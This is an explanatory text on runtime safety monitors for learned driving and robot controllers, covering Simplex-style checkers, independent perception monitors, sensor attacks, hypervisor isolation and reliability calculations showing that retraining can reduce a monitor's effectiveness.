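Aksjonov and Kyrki never switched off the checker, so the experiment has no learned-only baseline. Such a baseline would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the network controls only the accelerator and the car would have had no brakes. The results are evidence that a penalty can teach a network to need its checker less often, but they are weak evidence of how many collisions the checker prevents. Aksjonov and Kyrki also describe the scene as relatively simple.

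### Paths that arrive late

SafetyNet's checks test whether a path is safe when it arrives, but a path can also arrive too late. If a car travels at 30 m/s and its planner freezes for a second, the car covers 30 metres on an old plan. The supervisor by Moller and colleagues, described in the previous section, therefore also checks the time since the last valid path:

t − t_recv ≤ T_max,

where t is the present time, t_recv the time when the last valid path arrived and T_max the longest permitted gap. If no path arrives in time, the supervisor reports a fault, whether the cause is a software error, a slow calculation or a broken computer. As a guide, Moller and colleagues cite a maximum response time of 100 milliseconds for autonomous vehicles, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres.

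The supervisor needs reliable timing itself, as the drone crashes with SOTER showed, so it runs on a separate processor with a real-time operating system. Moller and colleagues compared this processor with a desktop computer running an ordinary operating system over 800 path evaluations:

| | Real-time processor | Fast desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest time | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
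| Largest deviation from the average | 0.10 ms | 1.36 ms |

The desktop computer is usually six times faster, but its slowest evaluation took nine times its average. A designer has to reserve time for the slowest case, and the slower processor is better by that measure. The difference hardly matters yet with a limit of 100 milliseconds, but it would matter more if a full collision check made each evaluation much longer. Communication is a bigger problem at present, because messages between the planner and the supervisor sometimes took longer when data traffic was heavy.

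The prototype is still far from protecting a car. Moller and colleagues fed it recorded paths with artificial gaps inserted between them. The supervisor detected the gaps and logged warnings, but took no further action because they had not yet built a fallback. They plan to add a simple planner for emergency manoeuvres, then test the whole system in simulation and on a vehicle. Their results support the claim that a supervisor can run on time, but they did not compare a car's safety with and without one.

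### Safe commands that fail the mission

A checker can also approve a series of safe commands that never gets the vehicle to its destination. Suppose a delivery van has 8 kilometres left to drive and enough fuel for 10. If its planner keeps it in its lane past its exit, the checker can approve the command because staying in the lane is safe. But the detour adds 3 kilometres, so the van will run out of fuel a kilometre from its destination.

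Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor to catch this kind of mistake. Engineers describe a mission by the required checkpoints, the goal, any restricted areas and the remaining fuel. When the planner proposes a command, the monitor simulates the next few steps and checks at each one that the vehicle keeps a safe distance from other traffic and the road edge, and that it can still complete the mission. If either check fails at any step, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller follows the lane at a lower speed.

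Tsai and Hariri corrupted the planner's commands in a motorway simulator so that the vehicle would skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste fuel. They ran 108 drives with each type of monitor.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Drives that entered a restricted area | Fallbacks per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
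| Driving safety and mission, several steps ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The third monitor intervened most often of these but achieved almost nothing, because the mission was usually beyond saving by the time it detected a problem. The proposed monitor also worked better when it predicted further ahead. Predicting four steps instead of one raised the share of missions completed from 52% to 72% and cut use of the fallback from almost 17 times per drive to about five. Predicting six or eight steps brought little further improvement.

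The test favoured the new monitor, since the injected faults were of the kinds it checks for. The Simplex monitor detected none of them because it had no information about checkpoints, areas or fuel. The 108 drives also used only three layouts and three random seeds, so results in other settings may vary by more than the reported margin of about 8 or 9 percentage points.

The main planner in these experiments was rule-based, but Tsai and Hariri also ran a smaller test with a learned one, a network already trained to drive on a simulated motorway. They didn't retrain it for missions. It completed 28% of 36 missions without a monitor, 25% with a monitor for driving safety and 75% with the mission monitor. The first two results differ by one mission. The mission monitor helped a lot, but it would probably have had less to correct if the network had been trained to complete missions.

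To measure false alarms, Tsai and Hariri also ran drives without injected faults. The monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. The rate rose as the lookahead increased to six steps, then fell to 2% at eight, which is hard to explain. The reported completion rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each setting may have had only about six drives, too few to identify a trend.

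Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions, and in all of them the fallback had activated but wasn't enough. The monitor detected the problem late or not at all in only nine. It detected the rest in time, but the fallback couldn't solve them by slowing down and following the lane. Twenty-four of the 30 missions involved a breach of the driving safety limits, often in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri recommend a backup that can plan a new route to complete the mission.

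Such a monitor could partly check whether a car drives sensibly, the question raised in the previous section. With a time limit, it would eventually flag a car that waits for hours behind a broken-down van. But it can only check goals that engineers have written down.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA announced its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a launch on US roads planned for 2026. The software can steer, brake and accelerate from one address to another, but it is a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it. An end-to-end learned model does the core driving. It takes in sensor data and outputs a path, without separate hand-designed stages for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning. A classical safety stack runs in parallel as a guardrail. On its product page, NVIDIA describes this stack as safety-certified and says it includes perception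 and planning.

According to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler, classical stack when confidence is low. This resembles a switching design, but a Simplex monitor ignores the network's confidence. If NVIDIA's evaluator relied only on that confidence, it would miss mistakes the network was confident about. In his brief remark, Huang did not say what else the evaluator tests, and the classical stack may well check the path directly.

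A second difficulty is that confidence is likely to be low in unusual scenes, which are also hard for a planner with hand-written rules. The classical stack can still be useful there if it only has to slow down or stop. In the CLA, a human driver can also help. According to NVIDIA's safety report, if heavy rain affects the sensors, for example, the system is designed to hand control to the driver, or to come to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a later car for robotaxi services that also runs both stacks in parallel. A driverless robotaxi would need the classical stack or another backup to reach a safe state without human help.

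The CLA received five stars from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. NVIDIA says the car's active safety features, which help avoid accidents or make them less severe, contributed to the rating. The rating covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, so it doesn't measure how often the classical stack corrects the learned one. NVIDIA also reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its DriveOS 6.0 operating system to the strictest level of ISO 26262, and that TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. A sound operating system helps the checker run reliably but doesn't ensure that it tests for the right hazards.

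A Quartz reporter rode in the car through San Francisco, where it encountered a stopped delivery van, an oncoming bus and pedestrians crossing the street. The reporter described the ride as having "zero drama". This account is independent, but one ride is weak evidence about rare failures. Even a car that crashed once every 217 miles, as SafetyNet did in simulation, would complete a 10-mile ride without a crash about 95% of the time.

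### Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi in which a learned model generates paths and a separate onboard layer verifies them. One part of the underlying model combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. Another part uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, this second part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. An obstacle check alone could approve the path past the fire, so the decision to avoid it depends on the learned model.

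The validation layer also uses machine learning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The limits may be fixed rules, but any learned part of the checker would be as hard to verify as the planner. The main model also produces signals for the validation layer, so the two aren't fully separate. Waymo doesn't explain which path the car follows when the layer rejects one.

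A second learned system, the Critic, searches recordings and simulations for poor driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the planner on them and tests the retrained planner in simulation before releasing it. This can correct faults that no rule covers, but only after they have appeared on the road or in simulation.

Waymo states, based on its own comparison, that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, after well over 100 million miles without a driver. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, links the publication to an effort to build trust after several incidents in which pets died. The pet deaths don't disprove the claim about serious injuries, which concerns a different kind of harm.

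### The case for end-to-end learning

In a modular system, engineers decide what each part passes on to the next. A perception module might report a pedestrian's position and speed but not that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, so the planner can't take that into account. NVIDIA argues that separate modules also create inefficiencies and errors that slow development at scale. In its safety report, NVIDIA adds that a unified model avoids overcomplicated chains of software and handles a scene as a whole.

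Waymo found that a large collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, and it now uses fewer, larger models. But it rejects end-to-end systems, which go straight from camera images to steering commands, because engineers can't easily work out how such a system reached a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, also warns that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, or produce false information. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that rely on end-to-end systems, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

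Waymo and NVIDIA both combine a learned model with a checker, and the more important difference between them is what the checker can inspect. A checker needs the positions of obstacles to test a steering command for collisions. Waymo trains its model end to end but also has it output objects, road features and other explicit descriptions, which the validation layer can use. NVIDIA gives its classical stack its own perception. This makes the checker depend less on the model it is checking, but it requires a complete second system, which Waymo avoids building.

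NVIDIA's safety report also recommends adding guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to generative AI systems. Its argument for end-to-end learning therefore supports letting a network propose paths without trusting all of them.

### What a fleet's crash rate leaves out

A low crash rate can come from a good planner, a good checker or both. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers have ten. If the planner alone would have had 20, the checker prevents 95% of its crashes, but if the planner alone would have had 1.05, the checker prevents only about 5%. The fleet's crash rate is the same in both cases, even though it couldn't operate without the checker in the first and hardly needs it in the second.

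The rejection rate would help to distinguish these cases, but developers would also have to estimate what would have happened if the car had followed each rejected path. A checker that rejects one path per mile may be preventing crashes or interrupting harmless manoeuvres. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has public, precise rules, which makes its tests easier to examine, but a proof about the rules can't show how often a particular planner would break them in traffic.

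The checker's effect on safety has to be estimated in simulation, because no responsible company would switch off its checker on public roads. Waymo considers replayed traffic inadequate, so other vehicles in its simulator respond to the car. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well the simulator models those responses. The model is hardest to check for dangerous paths, because the checker has kept the cars from driving them.

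## What if the monitor shares sensors, perception or hardware with the learned component?

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a lorry that has stopped across its lane. A neural network turns the sensor data into a list of nearby objects but leaves out the lorry. Using this list, the learned planner proposes to continue at 15 m/s. The monitor checks the path against the same list, correctly calculates that it crosses none of the listed objects, and approves it. The car hits the lorry even though neither the monitor's program nor the proof behind it contains an error.

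Similar failures have happened on real roads. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed fatal crashes involving automated driving and found public investigation reports for four. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, it changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

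*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) calls a car's picture of its surroundings its "world model". A monitor that relies on the planner's world model can detect a bad plan but not a perception error. The paper puts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and set-based verification in this category. Running a second copy of the same perception software doesn't help, because if one copy misses a lorry, the other will too. To catch perception errors, the monitor has to get its information in a different way.

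### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. A complete driving system, which includes the neural networks, normally controls the car. Alongside it, a conventional program looks for obstacles in the data from the car's LiDAR. Whenever either part updates its detections, the monitor works through these steps:

1. It takes each obstacle that the conventional program has found and checks whether the network's detections cover it.
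2. If they don't, it checks whether the car could hit the obstacle within the time it needs to stop.
3. If so, it brakes and abandons the trip until the fault is gone.

The conventional detector can be simple because its task is narrower than the network's. It doesn't need to distinguish a bus from a wall, since the car must avoid both, and it can ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle. Engineers need a firm limit on how much it overestimates distances, because overestimates are dangerous. Underestimates make the car brake too early, which is inconvenient but safe.

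The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, so it measures a column of points in each direction. The algorithm goes up the column and calculates the slope of the line between neighbouring points. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

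Bansal and colleagues prove that, on flat ground, checking for a change in slope above a threshold always detects a vertical obstacle if at least two beams hit it. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle rises at some angle α. The slope therefore changes by α degrees at the first obstacle point and by 90 − α at the second. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one must be 45 degrees or more, which is far above the threshold.

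Whether two beams hit the obstacle depends on its height and distance. Beams 0.3 degrees apart are 21 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so at least two will hit an obstacle more than 42 centimetres tall. At 80 metres, the obstacle would have to be twice as tall. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to tilted surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads and measurement noise.

From the detection distance, they calculate a safe speed. Let D be the distance at which the detector is certain to find the obstacle, minus a safety margin. Let a be the car's braking and L the computing delay. The car must be able to stop within D:

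vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D, which gives v ≤ √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL.

For their simulated car, with a = 7.5 m/s² and a delay of L = 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 metres, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. Because its beams are widely spaced, they are guaranteed to detect the back of a saloon car, assumed to be 75 centimetres tall, only at short range. Increasing the delay to 0.1 seconds would lower the limit only to about 17 m/s, so more closely spaced beams would raise the limit much more than a faster computer would.

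The guarantee applies to obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. It also requires the laser beams to return to the sensor, which very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, the simulated LiDAR would have a range of 10 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, its range would be 1 metre, but its lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres away, so it could not detect the road and the guarantee would no longer hold.

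### Testing the conventional detector

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. After they removed obstacles that were too close for the main LiDAR or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 labelled obstacles remained. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real obstacle or in the wrong place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two parts.

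This agrees with the proof but would be weak evidence without it, because the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves. Even 7,565 independent detections without a miss would only be good evidence that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the network's detections. In another third, the car braked from the start, which is the safest possible response. Below 17.71 m/s, the two groups had identical outcomes, so waiting for the monitor to detect the obstacle itself did not make the car less safe. Cars in both groups could still collide, since a car at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop and some runs began with only 10. Above 17.71 m/s, cars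 that relied on the monitor collided more often than those that braked at once.

The proof covers missed obstacles but not false detections, so it doesn't show how often the car would brake for no reason. The monitor also has no information about lanes, and may brake for a parked vehicle that the car would safely pass.

### Synergistic Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, lets the network and the conventional monitor exchange information to reduce unnecessary braking. The monitor receives the lane boundaries that the network has detected. It brakes for an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away. The monitor also reports an obstacle that the network has missed to the planner and requests a new path. The car follows the new path if it passes the monitor's checks, and brakes otherwise.

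Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use unverified information. *Synergistic Simplex* uses a diagram of how data, and therefore faults, pass between functions to derive a condition for exceptions. The monitor may use a learned output if no path in the diagram connects it with the obstacle detection that the monitor is checking. For example, the monitor may not use the output of a program that prepares data for the network's obstacle detector, because one fault in that program could then cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. Lane detection meets the condition because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's results.

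However, two functions can count as independent under this definition even if both depend on a third. In the tested car, a single network calculates both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. If glare disturbs both outputs, the network might miss an obstacle and also shift the lane boundary. The monitor would detect the obstacle but not brake for it, because the obstacle would appear to be in the next lane.

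The proof excludes this case by assuming that the lane boundaries are correct. *Synergistic Simplex* defends the assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, because a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous with or without a monitor. But by the paper's own calculation, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose the lane fault alone has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing one if nothing stops the car, and the lane fault has a 40% chance of misleading the monitor. The risk of an accident is then 10% with Perception Simplex, 28% with Synergistic Simplex and 55% without a monitor.

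In the main experiments, a learned driving system, TransFuser++, controlled a car in a simulator without other traffic. To simulate a failure to detect an obstacle, the researchers recorded the system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
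| Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Lane information therefore prevented most of the unnecessary stops. In the remaining three runs, the car braked because the detected lane boundaries placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. Ten runs per combination are enough to show a large difference but not to measure it precisely. Lane detection worked well in these experiments, so the runs don't test what happens when it fails.

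TransFuser++ can't take instructions from a monitor, so the researchers tested the request for a new path in a different simulator with another planner. The car completed 29 of 39 routes despite an undetected obstacle in its lane, usually by changing lanes before it had to brake. No car has yet used both links at once. Both designs assume stationary obstacles and working sensors, so the guarantee would suit a motorway with separated traffic better than a street where people cross.

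### The Safety Shell

Hanselaar and colleagues compare several ways to give a monitor an independent view. These methods differ mainly in what the monitor does when the two world models disagree.

| Design | What the monitor checks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One world model | The path, using the planner's own world model | Cannot detect perception errors |
| Separate safety world model | The path, using a second, simpler world model | Stops for objects that only the second model contains, even if they don't exist |
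| Comparison of world models | The path and all differences between the two models | Also stops for harmless differences |
| Shared free space | The path, after the planner has used only space that both models show as free | Drives more cautiously |
| Two safety world models | The path, using all three world models | Still has only a limited response to danger |

Perception Simplex also compares world models, but it ignores differences that couldn't lead to a collision. This avoids some of the unnecessary stops in the third design.

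A simple backup, such as an emergency stop, isn't safe everywhere, and adding a second world model doesn't change that. Hanselaar and colleagues therefore propose the Safety Shell, which chooses among several driving channels, each with its own world model and planner. If one channel's path looks dangerous, the car may be able to switch to another and continue instead of stopping.

This requires more than a single backup does. Engineers need to build several planners that can drive, and the channels must differ both in how they perceive the road and in how they respond to it. If a fixed budget is divided among several teams to do this, each team's program will be less reliable, according to Sha's model of software reliability.

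The program that chooses among the channels must also handle disagreements between them. Suppose one of three channels detects an object in the lane and the other two don't. If the car always follows the most cautious channel, every false detection slows it down. If it follows the majority, it may hit an object that only one channel can detect. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreement doesn't show which channel is wrong, because none of them has direct access to the truth.

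In numerical simulations, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more often. The simulations compare designs under the same assumptions, so they are better evidence about which design is preferable than about how safe a real car would be. The benefit also depends on how often the channels make the same mistakes, which engineers would have to measure on the real channels.

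### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to use an out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the network's training data. The detector needs no second world model, but it is often a learned component itself.

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, combine such a detector with moving horizon estimation, a control engineering method that finds the system state that best explains the measurements from a short past period. They use the same idea to estimate how reliable a network currently is, based on several recent moments instead of a single alarm. Their network predicts the movements of other road users, and the estimate is meant to let the car intervene when the predictions become unreliable.

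The method reportedly worked in three simulated scenarios. Three are enough to show that it can help, but far too few to estimate how many hazards it would miss. Making networks more robust to unfamiliar inputs also does not guarantee protection against situations that nobody has anticipated.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar images can't replace a verified monitor, because familiarity doesn't show whether the car is safe. The network can overlook an ordinary lorry in daylight, even when the image closely resembles its training data. The detector may also flag a car with an unusual paint pattern that is easy to avoid. Engineers can't write down exactly which images count as familiar, so they have no complete specification to verify the detector against.

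False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of them but also flags 5% of familiar scenes. It misses five unfamiliar scenes and raises 4,995 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are false. A car shouldn't brake hard for such alarms, but it could slow down if they repeat. The detector in Cofer's taxiing aircraft had a similarly minor role.

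### Attacks on inputs and measurements

An attacker can exploit the same shared parts that make accidental faults dangerous. Suppose an attacker puts a printed pattern on a wall, and the pattern makes a robot's camera network steer towards the wall. A monitor that measures the distance to the wall with a LiDAR can still stop the robot in time. It needs only that distance, so it doesn't have to recognise the pattern or detect the attack.

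The monitor loses this advantage if the attacker can falsify the distance. For example, the robot might need 10 metres to stop when the wall is 8 metres away, but the LiDAR reports 30. The monitor calculates correctly from the false distance and lets the robot continue, even though the robot can no longer stop before the wall.

*Perception Simplex* explicitly excludes attacks on the LiDAR, and *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that all sensors work. Nesti and colleagues also leave out sensor faults and attacks, although they recommend a separate monitor to look for them. A simple check is to compare the sensor's measurements with the vehicle's movement. If the vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary wall, the measured distance should fall by a metre every tenth of a second. This check can reveal a sensor that keeps reporting 30 metres, but not one whose false measurements fall at the right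 rate. Adding a second kind of sensor makes an attack harder, as long as the attacker can't falsify both in the same way.

### Isolating the network on one computer

An attacker who controls the monitor's computer could change the measurements, the switching rule or the commands to the motors. The attacker is likely to get in through the learned component, because it usually runs on a large operating system with many software libraries and perhaps an internet connection. Engineers can put the monitor on a separate computer, but this adds size, weight and power consumption.

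Nesti and colleagues (2025, 2026) instead isolate the two parts on a single chip. They use a hypervisor called CLARE, a small program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system. CLARE assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each machine and prevents the machines from using each other's. One machine runs the neural network, and the other runs the monitor and the backup controller.

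On the pendulum, the network's machine has three processor cores and runs Linux, while the safety machine has one core and runs a real-time operating system. Only the safety machine can read the sensors and control the motor. An attacker who takes over the network's machine can therefore send bad commands, but can't directly operate the motor or alter the monitor, unless the hypervisor has a flaw.

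This protection adds little delay. On the rover, more than 99% of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the two machines within 10 microseconds, and each control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. On the pendulum, the network's slowest command arrived only 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond limit, so a slightly larger network could start to miss that limit and would then be in control less often.

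The rover is a small four-wheeled vehicle that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is near and to 1 m/s when it is nearer, then stops the rover if it comes closer still. Nesti and colleagues chose these distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. They tested the monitor in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. The monitor slowed it down in stages, and it stopped before the wall.
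- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attack by doubling the network's commands, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, but the monitor limited its speed, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

The third test supports the claim that the monitor can limit the effect of manipulated commands. It is weaker evidence about isolation, because Nesti and colleagues changed the commands through a channel they had built for the test and didn't try to break through the hypervisor. They concede that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. CLARE can also shut down a compromised machine and restore a clean copy, but the experiments don't include this. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the company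 that makes CLARE, so an independent security test would be especially useful.

The attack also invalidated an assumption behind the monitor's settings. Nesti and colleagues had kept the stopping distances at the sides short, because longer ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could never request more than 1 m/s, which was no longer true once the commands were doubled. The rover didn't hit a wall, but a monitor that treats the network as untrustworthy shouldn't depend on a limit inside the network. A fixed speed limit in the safety machine would remove this dependence.

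The rover's two machines also rely on the same LiDAR data. The safety machine reduces this data to three distances, one ahead and one on each side, which the monitor checks, and sends them to the network, which uses them to steer. If the program that calculates the distances misses an obstacle, the network may steer the rover towards it and the monitor won't intervene, however well the hypervisor separates the two machines. The camera doesn't help, since the rover uses it only to recognise a code at the end of the corridor.

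Isolation also made the rover harder to design and test, because the engineers had to divide its network and USB ports between the two machines. They ran a reduced version of Linux in the safety machine because it supported the sensors and other software they needed. The rover met its deadlines in the tests, but Linux offers weaker timing guarantees than the pendulum's real-time system. Both machines still depend on one chip and one power supply, so a failure in either could stop the learned component, the monitor and the backup controller together.

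## How much risk does a monitor remove, and can further training weaken it?

A monitor reduces the accident rate in proportion to the share of dangerous outputs it catches. If it misses one in a thousand, accidents become a thousand times rarer. Further training can weaken this protection, because the miss rate depends on which mistakes the learned component makes. In one simulation, further training made a driving network safer on its own, but with the same monitor the car crashed more often than before.

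### Multiplying the two rates

The basic relation is

hazard rate = rate of dangerous outputs × chance that the monitor misses one, given that it occurs.

If a network produces 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs an hour, or one every 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour, or one accident every ten million hours. A miss includes any case in which the monitor reacts too late to prevent harm.

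The condition "given that it occurs" matters because the network and the monitor may fail for the same reason. Suppose 1% of the dangerous outputs come from a fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting them, such as dirt on a shared sensor. These outputs alone cause 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. The other 99% add about 10⁻⁷, so the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times as high as before. Even a monitoring program that caught every other dangerous output would lower the rate only to 10⁻⁶.

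Engineers like this relation because it saves testing. To show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁷ an hour, a fleet would have to drive for about 30 million hours without an accident. Showing with the same confidence that each factor is low enough takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous output from the network, and 3,000 simulated dangers without a miss by the monitor. But this works only if the simulated dangers resemble the ones the network causes in practice.

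### A channel that may be perfect

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two complex programs to find how often both fail together, even if separate teams wrote the programs, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each program independently fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each program then fails in one situation in 1,000, and multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in a million situations. The programs actually fail together once in 10,000 situations, which is 100 times as often.

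*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this problem by pairing a complex channel, A, with a channel B that is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A perfect channel never has a critical failure. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

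Let pA be the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would shut the reactor down.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect regardless of what is happening in the reactor, so learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails this time. The probability of both is therefore pA × pB.

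If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Engineers can rarely estimate how often the two channels fail together, and the proof doesn't require that estimate. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe the systems the proof covers as special cases, because one channel has to be very simple.

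Engineers still have to find values for pA and pB. Random tests that reproduce real operating conditions can support values of pA down to about 10⁻⁴. The value of pB is a judgement about how far assessors trust the proofs and tests of B, and Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of making it. Both judgements can also be wrong for the same reason, for example if engineers built both channels to a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such common causes:

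probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the example's result to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers then reduced both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴, the product would become a thousand times smaller, but the total would only halve. At that point, checking the shared requirements is more useful than improving either channel.

When a monitor watches a component that runs continuously, the corresponding limit on the failure rate is M + F × pB, where F is the component's own failure rate and M covers failures of shared parts such as sensors. The formula doesn't depend on which mistakes the component makes, because a perfect monitor catches all of them. Retraining a network can therefore change F but can't weaken the monitor.

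However, the claim of perfection covers only how the monitor checks a property, not whether engineers chose the right one. A program that compares clutch pressure with a limit could plausibly be perfect, and exceeding that limit is closely related to the danger. But a program that estimates from LiDAR data whether a car is about to crash will miss some crashes even if its code has no errors.

### When a better driver crashes more often

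Engineers have to measure what share of dangers an imperfect monitor catches. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call it "illusory" to think that engineers can measure this share once and keep using the result while the network changes.

Terrosi and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car through a town, and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor was a conventional program that tracked objects ahead with a LiDAR, a sensor the network didn't use, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to them. Each version attempted 2,400 trips without the monitor, and each trip ended when the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trips with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before each crash, and counted how many crashes it prevented. The table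 shows the results for traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The monitor's program hadn't changed, but its miss rate rose from 25% to 40%. Crashes the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those it couldn't prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

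Across four levels of traffic, the car with the monitor crashed an average of 0.154 times per kilometre with version 2 and 0.174 times with version 5. An engineer who assumed the monitor was as effective with version 5 as with version 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5, which is 39% too low.

In a simplified example of this effect, a fleet's network makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year. In 90 cases it approaches a stationary lorry too fast, and the monitor always stops the car in time. In the other ten it turns across the path of a fast cyclist, whom the monitor detects too late. Retraining then removes 80 of the lorry mistakes, perhaps because they are common enough for the network to learn from. The monitor still misses the ten cyclist mistakes, which are now half of the remaining 20, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50% although there are no more accidents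 than before.

The fleet becomes less safe if the network makes more of the mistakes that the monitor misses. If the network has learned to turn faster, it might make 15 cyclist mistakes instead of 10. Accidents then rise by half, even though the network makes only a quarter as many mistakes in total.

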